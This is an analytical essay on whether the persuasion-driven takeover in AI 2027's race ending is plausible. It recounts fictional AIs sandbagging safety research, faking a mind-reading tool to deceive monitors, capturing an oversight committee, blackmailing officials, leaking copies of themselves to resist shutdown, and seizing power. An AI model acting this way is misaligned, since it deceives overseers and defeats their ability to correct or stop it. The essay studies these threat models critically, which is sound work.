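# Is superhuman persuasion plausible? An objection to AI 2027's race ending

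## How Agent-5 wins trust in the race ending

*AI 2027* is a forecast about advanced AI, told as a story that runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. According to the project's *About Us* page, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best AI, may keep using Agent-4, a system that the company's own safety staff suspect of working against them. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers come in, the company switches to AIs that people can monitor, and humans stay in charge. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs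 its successor, Agent-5, to secretly serve it, and AIs end up running the world.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* (2025) first. They explain that they had no particular outcome in mind. They kept asking what would happen next, and they discarded the draft and started again many times. In the resulting story, Agent-5 takes over with very little force. In 2027 it has no robot army, and people could still switch it off. It gains power because executives, officials and eventually the public hand it over, mostly in well under a year. Critics who can accept very fast progress in coding or research often balk at this part of the scenario.

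### October 2027: the vote on Agent-4

Some of the trust predates Agent-5. In June 2027 OpenBrain's managers start taking strategic advice from Agent-3, an earlier system, on matters such as how to divide resources and handle the government. They are wary at first but become less so as its short-term advice turns out well. But in August the President wonders whether the AIs are flattering him ahead of a betrayal, as people have done throughout his career. That month, officials and OpenBrain also agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres.

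Testers then find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, almost as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, though the probes are prone to false alarms. A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, which includes both government representatives and company leaders.

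The safety researchers ask the Committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The Committee votes 6–4 to continue.

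Agent-5 does not exist yet when the vote takes place, so it has no part in persuading anyone. The case for continuing is made by people, using an argument about China that they could make however persuasive the AI was. One changed vote would have produced a tie. Afterwards OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders readily conclude that the problem is solved.

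### November 2027: the Committee and the President

After the vote, Agent-4's main task is to build its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. When humans ask about the research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them to follow. OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November, running 400,000 copies that share a memory.

Agent-5 first has to win over the Oversight Committee. It learns the company's internal politics from OpenBrain's email and Slack messages, including what would alarm or reassure the Committee. It then makes sure that alarming evidence never appears, and it produces reassuring evidence very quickly. In an example that Kokotajlo and colleagues give in a footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool returns correct results in every test case but falsely reports Agent-5's own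 thoughts as harmless, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

Not much of this is persuasion in the sense of talking somebody round. The Committee draws fairly sensible conclusions from evidence that Agent-5 has rigged. The authors also stress how easy the job is, since the Committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing had gone wrong since, and China was close behind. (They write that it decided this "months ago", although by their own dates the vote is at most two months old and may be only weeks old.)

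Agent-5 secures the Committee's trust with demonstrations. Its copies build prototypes to show how, with more autonomy, it could run power plants and datacentres better, develop profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain, and help the military gain a decisive lead over China. The Committee is delighted and grants it more autonomy in all of these areas within the same month. The Committee keeps the monitoring system, but two of the three older AIs that do the monitoring are too weak to keep up, the third is Agent-4, and Agent-5 designed much of the system.

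China, meanwhile, wants a treaty to pause AI development and offers unprecedented concessions to get one. Its leader fears what a more advanced American AI could do to his government, and his own safety researchers have alarmed him with arguments that the AIs may be misaligned, meaning that they have goals their makers never intended. Most of the American public favours negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop while it is winning, and he agrees with them. Agent-5 has by now shaped what those leaders believe about its safety, but the story has no scene in which it argues the President out of a treaty itself, and the people who do so are human.

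### December 2027: the advisers' adviser

In December, access expands to the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. They talk to Agent-5 directly, over video calls with a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone who has access does so for hours every day. They come to believe it is the best employee they have ever had, and on most matters they are right. It explains complicated issues better than any human can, and it is better than they are at finding ways to reach their own goals. AI 2027 predicts that within a few months it will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would find losing it both a practical handicap and like losing a close friend.

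A few people refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs if they are not, though Agent-5 is gracious to them. Rivals who use it outperform both groups. Fear of such a rival is therefore enough to make an ambitious official start consulting Agent-5, even without believing in it.

Agent-5 uses these relationships sparingly. When it gives advice, it plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. It trades favours, for example by telling a politician that a certain senator would go along with their plans in return for help on something else. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when discovery is extremely unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly launch a coup at this stage, but it holds back because humans could probably still shut it down and because it cares more about reliability than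 speed. The few people who warn that it is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence, and the public remembers earlier alarms about AI bioweapons and mass disinformation that came to nothing. AI 2027 says that December 2027, two or three months after the vote on Agent-4, is probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

### 2028: the public and the generals

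By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-5's copies think at about 200 times human speed, so half a calendar year amounts to roughly a century of activity among them (200 × 0.5 = 100). OpenBrain now releases the system to everyone, based on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) showing that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, this claim is true, but it has no bearing on Agent-5's own goals.

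Public opinion has to change the most, and Agent-5 changes it far more through results than through arguments. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. A year later, people are losing their jobs but are happy to be replaced, because copies of Agent-5 in government are managing the change so well, the economy is growing extraordinarily fast, and the politicians Agent-5 advises are generous to those who lose out. New medicines also arrive every week.

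The AI safety community has become a joke because it predicted disasters that did not happen. Some of its members admit that they were wrong, and even the suspicious ones often mellow after long conversations with Agent-5, which AI 2027 describes as "so darn lovable and wise". This is the ending's clearest example of conversation softening people who are on their guard, though AI 2027 claims only that it happens often.

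Agent-5 also convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and it promises defences within a few months. The commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs are making the same case in Beijing, so each side's build-up makes the warnings given to the other more accurate. The AIs need to do little persuading after that. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace, under which a joint successor replaces them, and in mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

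### Persuasion and deference

Discussions of this plot tend to confuse several ideas. Superhuman persuasion, or superpersuasion, means changing people's beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders can. An AI lobbyist slightly better than the best human lobbyist would qualify. Unlimited persuasion is the much stronger idea that an AI could convince anyone of anything by words alone, and AI 2027's authors state outright that their story does not assume it. Deference means following an adviser because its advice has proved good, without being argued into each decision, as most people do with a trusted doctor.

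People defer to an adviser more because of its track record than its eloquence. But a track record builds up fastest on decisions whose results show quickly. An adviser can be right a hundred times about next month's budget, and people can then come to trust it on questions where nobody will know the answer for years, such as whether to give the adviser more power.

Most of what happens from December 2027 onwards is people deferring to Agent-5. The November campaign against the Committee combines superhuman persuasion with fraud, and the fraud depends as much on engineering (building the fake tool) as on understanding people. No stage involves unlimited persuasion.

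### How skilled Agent-5 is supposed to be

AI 2027 nonetheless rates Agent-5's political ability very highly. A dashboard beside the story on its website shows scores for several of the AIs' skills at each date. The scale runs from amateur through human professional to superhuman levels, and decimals show how far a system is from one level to the next. The bottom of the professional range means someone who makes a living at the skill but is worse at it than most who do. According to readers who have quoted the dashboard, Agent-5's scores for December 2027 are 4.0 in politics and 3.9 in forecasting, both of which count as "wildly superhuman".

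A score of 4.0 is much more than the plot seems to require. At least one reader thought Agent-5's political skill was merely superhuman until somebody pointed him to the score. The scale also ranks Agent-5 against people without using a unit, so a 4.0 can't be converted into votes changed or officials persuaded.

### The objection in two parts

One half of the objection is that Agent-5 learns to persuade people too fast. OpenBrain trained it explicitly for AI research, and it teaches itself other fields from whatever material is available. Yet it surpasses any group of humans at office politics in the same month that the company starts using it. An AI that writes code can test the code in seconds and try again, but to find out whether a cabinet secretary has come to trust it, it has to deal with the secretary, who thinks at human speed however many copies of Agent-5 are waiting for a reaction.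 AI 2027 concedes part of this in a footnote on mid-2028, which says that Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions and that some humans briefly remain better at niche skills. The footnote argues that Agent-5 makes up the difference by having read every book, learning faster than any person, and putting an enormous amount of reasoning into each decision.

The scenario's early date is a weaker objection than it used to be. When the scenario came out, its team's single most likely year for AI at this level was 2027, with median estimates somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The most recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is more aggressive. It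 was published on 10 November and reports that all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. However, these forecasts rely heavily on evidence about AI research and coding, so they leave open how quickly an AI would learn to win over a committee.

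The other half of the objection is that human institutions yield too fast and too completely. In October 2027 Congress is subpoenaing documents, European leaders are accusing the United States of creating a rogue AI, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By the end of December politics has become friendlier, the mood is "incredible optimism", and the most powerful people in Washington spend hours a day talking to the AI they were investigating. The story never returns to the subpoenas, and no court, agency or faction manages to slow matters down afterwards. That completeness is harder to believe than the speed, because humans can still shut Agent-5 off in late 2027, and a few determined people in the right offices might be enough to do it.

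Either half could be right without the other. An AI with a 4.0 in politics might still wait years for a bureaucracy to act. And if officials already wanted to trust Agent-5 and had a rival close behind them, they might defer to it even if it were no better at politics than a competent human lobbyist. How fast the AI had learned would then hardly matter.

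## Whether ordinary lobbying could capture a government in months

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected readers to doubt the persuasion in their story, and they respond in an appendix called "Superpersuasion". They don't claim that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. They answer "Well, maybe!" to the question of whether it could make someone betray their country just by typing at them, and a footnote points to the AI Box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out of confinement. They left this kind of persuasion out of the story because they are unsure that even a superintelligence could get a typical person to betray their country this way.

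In the appendix's account, Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying very well, with advantages that no human lobbyist has. It gives better advice sooner, reacts to events faster and predicts them better. Many important people already believe that it is trustworthy, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that belief faster than anyone can produce them against it. The people who trust it are also preoccupied with voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

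AI 2027 goes further and claims that its story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, critics who doubt that an AI could reach 4.0 in politics are disputing something the plot doesn't need.

### The lobbyist test

If Agent-5 kept its research ability, its speed, its many copies and its access to OpenBrain's email, but had only an average lobbyist's political skill, much of the plot could still happen. The 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 takes place before Agent-5 exists. The Committee's trust would probably still grow in November. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4's behaviour towards OpenBrain to that of a company trying to "capture" its regulator, which means getting the regulator to serve the company's interests. A lobbyist who could read the regulator's email and fake the inspection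 results wouldn't need much persuasive skill to do that.

Ordinary lobbying could also explain the President's refusal of a treaty with China, since human executives argue against it to a man inclined to agree. It could explain the military build-up of 2028 too. Arms lobbyists normally warn generals about an enemy's new weapons, and in the story China really is building them.

Officials would return even to a dull adviser if its advice were excellent, so usefulness explains why many of them consult Agent-5 in December. It doesn't so easily explain why almost everyone with access spends hours a day on it within weeks. The story relies on competition to bring in reluctant officials, but somebody would first have to lose an election, a budget fight, a promotion or something similar, and few of those contests finish in a month. Fear of losing could bring them in faster, though it would affect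 some officials more than others.

An average lobbyist would struggle most with the AI safety researchers, who suspect that Agent-5 is behaving well in order to gain power but mellow after long conversations. Months of good behaviour shouldn't reassure them much, because they would expect to see it whether or not they were right, so something in the conversations themselves has to change their minds. But the plot hardly depends on this, because by mid-2028 these researchers have no power to stop anything.

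The lack of resistance in Washington matters far more. Lobbyists often stall a bill, but here congressional investigators, courts, agencies and rival politicians all have to stay passive at once. Suppose 20 offices could each slow Agent-5 down, and it has a 95% chance of keeping each one passive. If those chances are independent, it succeeds with all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% each, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so a small advantage in skill matters a lot when every office must stay passive. The chances aren't actually independent, because the same faked evidence reassures everyone and officials take their cue from one another. One stubborn office might also achieve nothing by itself. Both points help Agent-5, but AI 2027's claim is still much easier to defend for each event separately than for all of them together.

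### Ninety days with one official

Agent-5's speed might seem to make up for its late start in politics. An official who talks to it for three hours a day over 90 days spends 270 hours with it. A human lobbyist who saw the same official for an hour a week would need more than five years to get that much time. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast as a human also does about 49 years' worth of thinking in those 90 days. It has the equivalent of 33 minutes to plan its next sentence when the official pauses for ten seconds, and 175 days between one day's session and the next.

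The multiplier of 200 may be too high for 2027. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo recalled that the AI's thinking speed rises from about 20 to 90 times the human rate over the scenario. Even at 90 times, the AI would have 22 years of thinking time to prepare.

That is enough time for the AI to read everything the official has published, master every bill on their desk, and draft a thousand versions of a memo. The AI could also rehearse with a simulated official. But if the simulation gets the person wrong, decades of practice will make the AI expert at handling the simulation instead of the official. It can correct the mistake only by observing the real official's reactions, which it can do for just three hours a day.

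Agent-5 gains more experience with people from having many copies than from thinking fast. Its copies share a memory, so each can use what the others learn. If 500 officials talk to it for 270 hours each, it gains 135,000 hours of experience, or about 67 years of full-time work for one lobbyist. But all of it comes from the same 90 days, so it can't include how a senator behaves during a hard re-election campaign that hasn't begun, or whether an official's trust survives the AI's first serious mistake.

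Patel raised a similar worry about AI research, that AIs might have to wait for data from the outside world. Kokotajlo replied that most of the feedback they need is inside the datacentres, where they can run experiments and see the results, and that a million copies could also connect to outside projects. His first point is a good one about AI research, but it doesn't apply to politics, where experiments have to be run on people. His second point does apply, to the extent that pooled conversations can substitute for long experience. Kokotajlo also told Patel that when an AI is bad at something, it is often because nobody trained it to do that, and OpenBrain trained Agent-5 to do AI research.

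### Rivals who push back

Politicians also resist in a way that software doesn't. People who are losing influence tend to notice, look for the cause and organise against it. This objection came up in a debate about a later scenario with a more ambitious plot, Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published on its blog on 21 October 2025. In it, OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself.

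Kastner's story relies more on persuasion than AI 2027 does. Agent-4 talks ambitious members of the Oversight Committee out of grabbing more power, partly by exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 then lobbies the government to merge rival American AI projects into OpenBrain's. It writes the chief executive's speeches, sabotages his rivals at important moments, and adjusts social media algorithms so that flattering stories about him spread. He acquires a personality cult and ends up as the real ruler behind a powerless president. Kastner originally wrote a military coup, but decided that an AI capable of one could probably do something subtler.

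A commenter on Kastner's scenario doubted that such subtle manipulation could achieve so much. The commenter guessed that an AI that was merely superhuman at politics could multiply the odds of the executive's takeover by ten at most, because many people want power and those who lose it usually realise that something is wrong. The commenter also thought that TikTok could probably never have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, even if it had wanted to.

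Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 1% chance to only about 9%, but a 10% chance to about 53%. The same commenter thought there was more than a 10% chance that America would keep racing despite large Chinese concessions, even without AI manipulation. By that estimate, a merely superhuman AI could make one of the race ending's main political events more likely than not. The commenter also thought that an AI with "wildly superhuman" political skill would probably succeed even in Kastner's plot.

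In reply, Kastner argued that Agent-5 might not have to be superhuman at politics. He thought an AI as good as the best humans would have a strong chance if it also knew what everyone wanted and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. He stressed that the chief executive starts out powerful and could conceivably have risen that far through luck and political talent. Another commenter compared Agent-5 to an army of a million robots, which might need only to be expert fighters to defeat the US Army, while a single robot would need astonishing skill.

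The robot comparison overstates the advantage of having more lobbyists, because a million of them would still be competing for the same few hours of a senator's day. Coordination is the stronger part of the argument. No human lobbyist privately advises the senator, the senator's staff, the main donor and the likely challenger, and remembers everything each of them said. An AI in that position could do a lot with slightly superhuman persuasion, or perhaps with less. It could also win over a few capable people and get them to work together, adding their skills and contacts to its own. Still, as another commenter pointed out, there is much more research on nudging large groups than on getting a particular person to do a particular thing, and the race ending depends on persuading particular people.

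### AIs loyal to their users

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts more of AI 2027's premises than most critics do but argues that people could still defend themselves. He wants a less centralised information system, and he wants everyone to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. With such an AI, a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent. Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt these tools in time would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

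Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He answered that in the race ending nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and OpenBrain only thinks it does. DeepCent's AIs might be clever enough to check Agent-5's claims, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust them anyway. A smaller company might work out how to build a trustworthy AI in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could be obstructing it through regulation and distractions. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a version of the story in which the defence works, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the analysers and when.

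Other commenters questioned how completely Agent-5 could block such efforts. Eli Lifland thought that a true superintelligence could probably stop people from learning how to test whether AIs are aligned, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans. Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeovers, suggested that one misaligned AI might betray the others in return for a deal with humans. Lukas Finnveden replied that AIs might instead cooperate and divide the gains, and that humans might eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

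Kokotajlo's answer is convincing if one company is far ahead and every leading AI is misaligned, but weaker if either condition fails. Under Buterin's proposal, an AI on an official's phone could find the flaws in a misleading argument, but it couldn't inspect the fake mind-reading tool inside OpenBrain's datacentre. Officials would need someone independent with access to the evidence.

The exchange also somewhat weakens the lobbyist claim. Finnveden suggested that the United States might give different military units different AIs. Kokotajlo gave three reasons why the country wouldn't guard against all of OpenBrain's AIs being misaligned: doing so would lose time against China, it had already decided that the AIs were safe, and the AIs were "superhuman at politics, persuasion, etc." and would steer the decision. Only the third reason requires the AIs to be more persuasive than an average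 lobbyist.

### Why Agent-4 doesn't talk its way out

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Committee turns against Agent-4, cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate, and eventually shuts it down. Agent-4 puts up almost no fight. If its successor can win over Washington a month or two later in the race ending, why can't Agent-4 win over the Committee's ten members?

One possible answer is that Agent-4's abilities are uneven, and it may be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics. The Committee might also act without warning it, although engineers would find it hard to prepare the cut-off secretly when Agent-4 handles much of the company's security. One could also say that a persuasive Agent-4 leads to the race ending, which makes the slowdown ending unrealistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from a research institute known for its pessimism about superintelligence,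 takes this last view and treats only the race ending as realistic.

That last answer defends the race ending but weakens the other ending. The first answer has a less obvious problem. If Agent-4's political skill can lag behind its research skill in October, the absence of that gap in Agent-5 by November needs an explanation. Kastner's scenario, which has the same timeline, makes the problem more visible by describing Agent-4 as superhumanly persuasive during 2027.

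Kokotajlo has since conceded part of the point. He called it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and wrote that Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist. His comment appears with the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario of what such resistance might look like. Steven Veld wrote the scenario as part of MATS, a research training programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible.

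Veld deliberately gives persuasion a larger role than it has in AI 2027. In his scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. The President orders Agent-4 and a rival's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists can't reach a clear verdict, but the President shuts Agent-4 down because it seems more likely than not to be misaligned.

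Agent-4 then leaks copies of itself online and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It says they needn't trust it completely, as long as they trust America less. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, cautiously start using it for low-stakes tasks. America's closest allies side with Washington. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner gain control of a lot of military technology, partly by hacking, but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space.

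So an AI that relies more on persuasion wins less than Agent-5 does. A scenario is a considered guess and can't show what would happen, but the contrast suggests that Agent-5 succeeds because, unlike Veld's Agent-4, it doesn't face a government that already has a good alternative or an AI that argues back.

### Persuasion or deference

"Persuasion" may also be the wrong word for what Agent-5 does. The early 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, by someone who has run many role-playing exercises based on AI 2027, rejects the picture of an AI as a salesman. It argues that it will usually be in an official's interest to believe the AI, and that the rare exceptions will be hard to notice.

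The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails. The AI is behind all of it. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so this time the politician listens. The author thinks AIs could get most people to accept slightly outlandish claims like this one, but doesn't think they could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

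Governments might adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, but the author points out that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary announced plans to put leading AI models on every Pentagon network. Rival AIs might also expose the lie. The author accepts that they could, if they wanted to and were in a position to notice it, but suspects that an official who saw two trusted AIs disagree might dismiss the disagreement as a glitch.

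One commenter compared such AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, and democracies survive it. The commenter expected the same with AI unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to it on almost everything. The commenter also found it odd to call this "persuasion" when the AI's persuasive ability hardly mattered. The author largely agreed that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, and thought that control over what people read and trust earned through visible success mattered more. The author added that human advisers rarely influence many decision-makers at once and leave most of the important thinking to the people they advise.

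The commenter is right about the word "deference", and that weakens the objection to AI 2027, because winning deference requires less skill at persuasion. But people usually defer less to an adviser who has a stake in the answer. A patient may follow a doctor's advice on surgery without letting the doctor rule on a complaint about the last operation. Agent-5 needs officials to rely on it, and on evidence it has shaped, when they decide how closely to watch it. At OpenBrain, the faked safety evidence and the Committee's existing beliefs make that easy. Agent-5 would have to do more persuading in Congress, where investigators had been demanding documents only weeks earlier.

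## Whether persuasion has a ceiling near the best humans

How much persuading Agent-5 could do in Congress depends partly on how much better than the best humans a persuader can be. The best chess programs beat every human easily, but in noughts and crosses a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Sceptics about superhuman persuasion suspect that persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, or at least that history's most persuasive people got most of the way to the limit.

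### The case for a ceiling

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist used cults as an example. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but Nostalgebraist doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracted people who strongly dislike cults. If Hubbard succeeded mainly with people who were already looking for something like Scientology, a more skilful Hubbard would soon run out of such people.

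Another sceptic extends the argument to politics and sales. Famous politicians tend to rise once or twice, and hardly any do so again in a different political environment, which suggests that they were the right person at the right time. Hypnotists do well with volunteers who want to be hypnotised. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople differ mostly in how well they pick their customers and how many they approach. The fields where a few people far outperform everyone else, such as chess and mathematics, have clear rules and reliable feedback, whereas politics is noisy and people resist anyone they think is manipulating them.

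The argument from noise is weaker than it looks, because noise makes a skill slower to learn and harder to see but doesn't stop some people from being much better at it than others. In poker, luck decides most single hands, but the better player wins over tens of thousands of them. Noise does mean that even a brilliant player can't be confident of winning a particular hand. Agent-5 faces a similar problem, because it has to persuade one particular Committee at the first attempt and can't choose a different audience.

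Lyndon Johnson is a partial exception to the claim about politicians. He was extraordinarily good at getting individual senators to vote his way, as majority leader and then as president, but he couldn't keep the public behind the Vietnam War. Persuading individuals and persuading crowds may be separate skills. The ceiling may be lower for crowds, since everyone hears the same message and pollsters can already find out which message most people like. This difference would favor Agent-5, whose first targets are individuals.

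The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but AI 2027 doesn't assume that persuasion is unlimited. Ten words is also a severe restriction, and even a superhuman chess program can lose to a mediocre player if half its pieces are missing. But an official who spends 270 hours with Agent-5 hears more than a million words from it, if it does half the talking at 150 words a minute.

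### Hubbard, Hitler and Muhammad

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to Nostalgebraist that the burden of proof falls on anyone who sets the limit of persuasion at the most extreme case seen so far. He argued by analogy that Socrates might have supposed nothing could get colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely did. Physicists found the real limit, absolute zero, through experiments and theory, and Alexander has seen no comparable evidence of a limit on manipulation.

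Alexander also thinks Hubbard is a poor candidate for the upper limit, because people stop calling a movement a "cult" when its leader is much more successful than Hubbard was. He puts Hitler a level higher. Hitler joined a party of 55 people and, by Alexander's account, became dictator of a great power in about ten years, converting some listeners who had come to his speeches hating him. Above Hitler he puts Muhammad, whom he calls a genius at creating movements, without suggesting that he was evil or manipulative. Muhammad began with his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander writes that the level above Muhammad is the one we should worry about.

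The ranking shows that one person can have far more influence than Hubbard had. It is weaker evidence about skill, because influence also depends on circumstances. Hitler's career is a rough test of how much circumstances matter, since Germany changed much faster than he did. He joined the party in 1919 and became chancellor in 1933, so his rise took closer to fourteen years than ten. In May 1928 the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote. After the Depression began and unemployment soared, they won 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler can hardly have become seven times as persuasive between the first two of those elections, even allowing for earlier bans on his public speaking. He also needed conservative politicians, who thought they could control him, to make him chancellor.

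Alexander anticipates some of this, pointing out that many countries have had racism and discontent but there has been only one Hitler. The circumstances may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient. A sceptic can answer that somebody else would have filled the role, and we can't rerun history to find out.

The objection that persuasion depends on circumstances is weaker against AI 2027, because the scenario gives Agent-5 very favourable ones, including a close rival and a Committee that wants to be reassured. Rasputin's career is a more awkward precedent for the scenario. He gained great influence over the Russian imperial family, largely because the Tsarina believed that he could heal her haemophiliac son. Other members of the elite were not won over, and some of them murdered him.

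### Combining many persuaders

Another argument for superhuman persuasion is that any one salesman, preacher or politician leaves most people unmoved, but most people are susceptible to somebody. An AI that had every gifted persuader's abilities, and knew which to use on each person, would be superhuman even if it invented no new techniques.

How superhuman an AI with many persuaders' combined skills would be depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose each of ten persuaders can win over a tenth of the population. If they appeal to different people, an AI with all their skills could win over everyone. If their audiences overlap only by chance, it could win over about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the same gullible tenth falls for all of them, the AI does no better than any one of them. Nostalgebraist's doubt about the super-Hubbard amounts to a guess that the overlap is large. Some of these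 abilities may also not transfer to an AI. For example, a veteran persuades other veterans partly because they share the experience of having served.

One attempt to organise the dispute sorts persuaders into levels:

| Level | What the persuader can do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade less well than a friend or a good salesperson | People know it is a computer and can close the laptop |
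| Ordinary human | Match the best salesperson at a local car dealership | An AI has no money, status or romance to offer in return |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history | Those people owed much to their circumstances |
| Many charismatic leaders at once | Do the same with a whole population, tailoring the approach to each person | People may fall into about a hundred types, so that finer tailoring adds little |
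| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they can't understand | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Total control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of | Words carry too little information, and brains may be too chaotic to predict |

The scale's author would be surprised if anything above the fourth row were possible, but the race ending doesn't require anything above it. An AI with an average lobbyist's skill would be in the second row, and Agent-5, as AI 2027 portrays it, belongs at least in the fourth. The doubt about the fourth row is fairly narrow, because even if tailoring stops helping after a hundred types, an AI that matched the best human persuaders in thousands of conversations at once would still have more influence than any one of them.

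### Persuading people against their own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think AI will far surpass humans in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. In many others, including these two, they argue that humans are already close to a limit set by chance, which they call "irreducible error".

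The words "against their own interest" exclude many famous feats of persuasion. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, used only a telephone to talk two armed bank robbers into surrendering, but surrender is often the best option left to robbers surrounded by police. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán lived in luxury in a Mexican prison, where the guards acted as his servants, but he had suitcases of cash to bribe them.

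Officials mostly benefit from Agent-5's advice too, except when it tricks them into relaxing their checks on it. If the prediction covers people who have been deceived about their own interest, human fraudsters already persuade people this way every day, and the question is how much better an AI could get at fraud. If it covers only people who understand what they are giving up, it could be correct without affecting the race ending.

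Alexander and his colleagues replied in July 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. They argue that the most talented person in a village of 100 is usually no match for the most talented person in a city of a million, and that someone who had never left their village couldn't have predicted Ronald Reagan's charisma. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) by 2010, and at teams of superforecasters by 2020. They add that evolution never selected humans for winning forecasting contests, so humans are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters.

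The evolutionary argument works better for forecasting than for persuasion. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who could win allies have gained by it and those who were easy to fool have lost, so humans have had a long time to get good at persuading and at resisting persuasion. The AI Futures Project also compares the supposed ceiling to guessing that nothing can travel faster than the fastest human runner. But while a machine can avoid the limits of a runner's body, some limits on persuasion lie in the listener, who is human even when the persuader is a machine. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) mentions theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits of this kind, but nobody has measured where those limits are.

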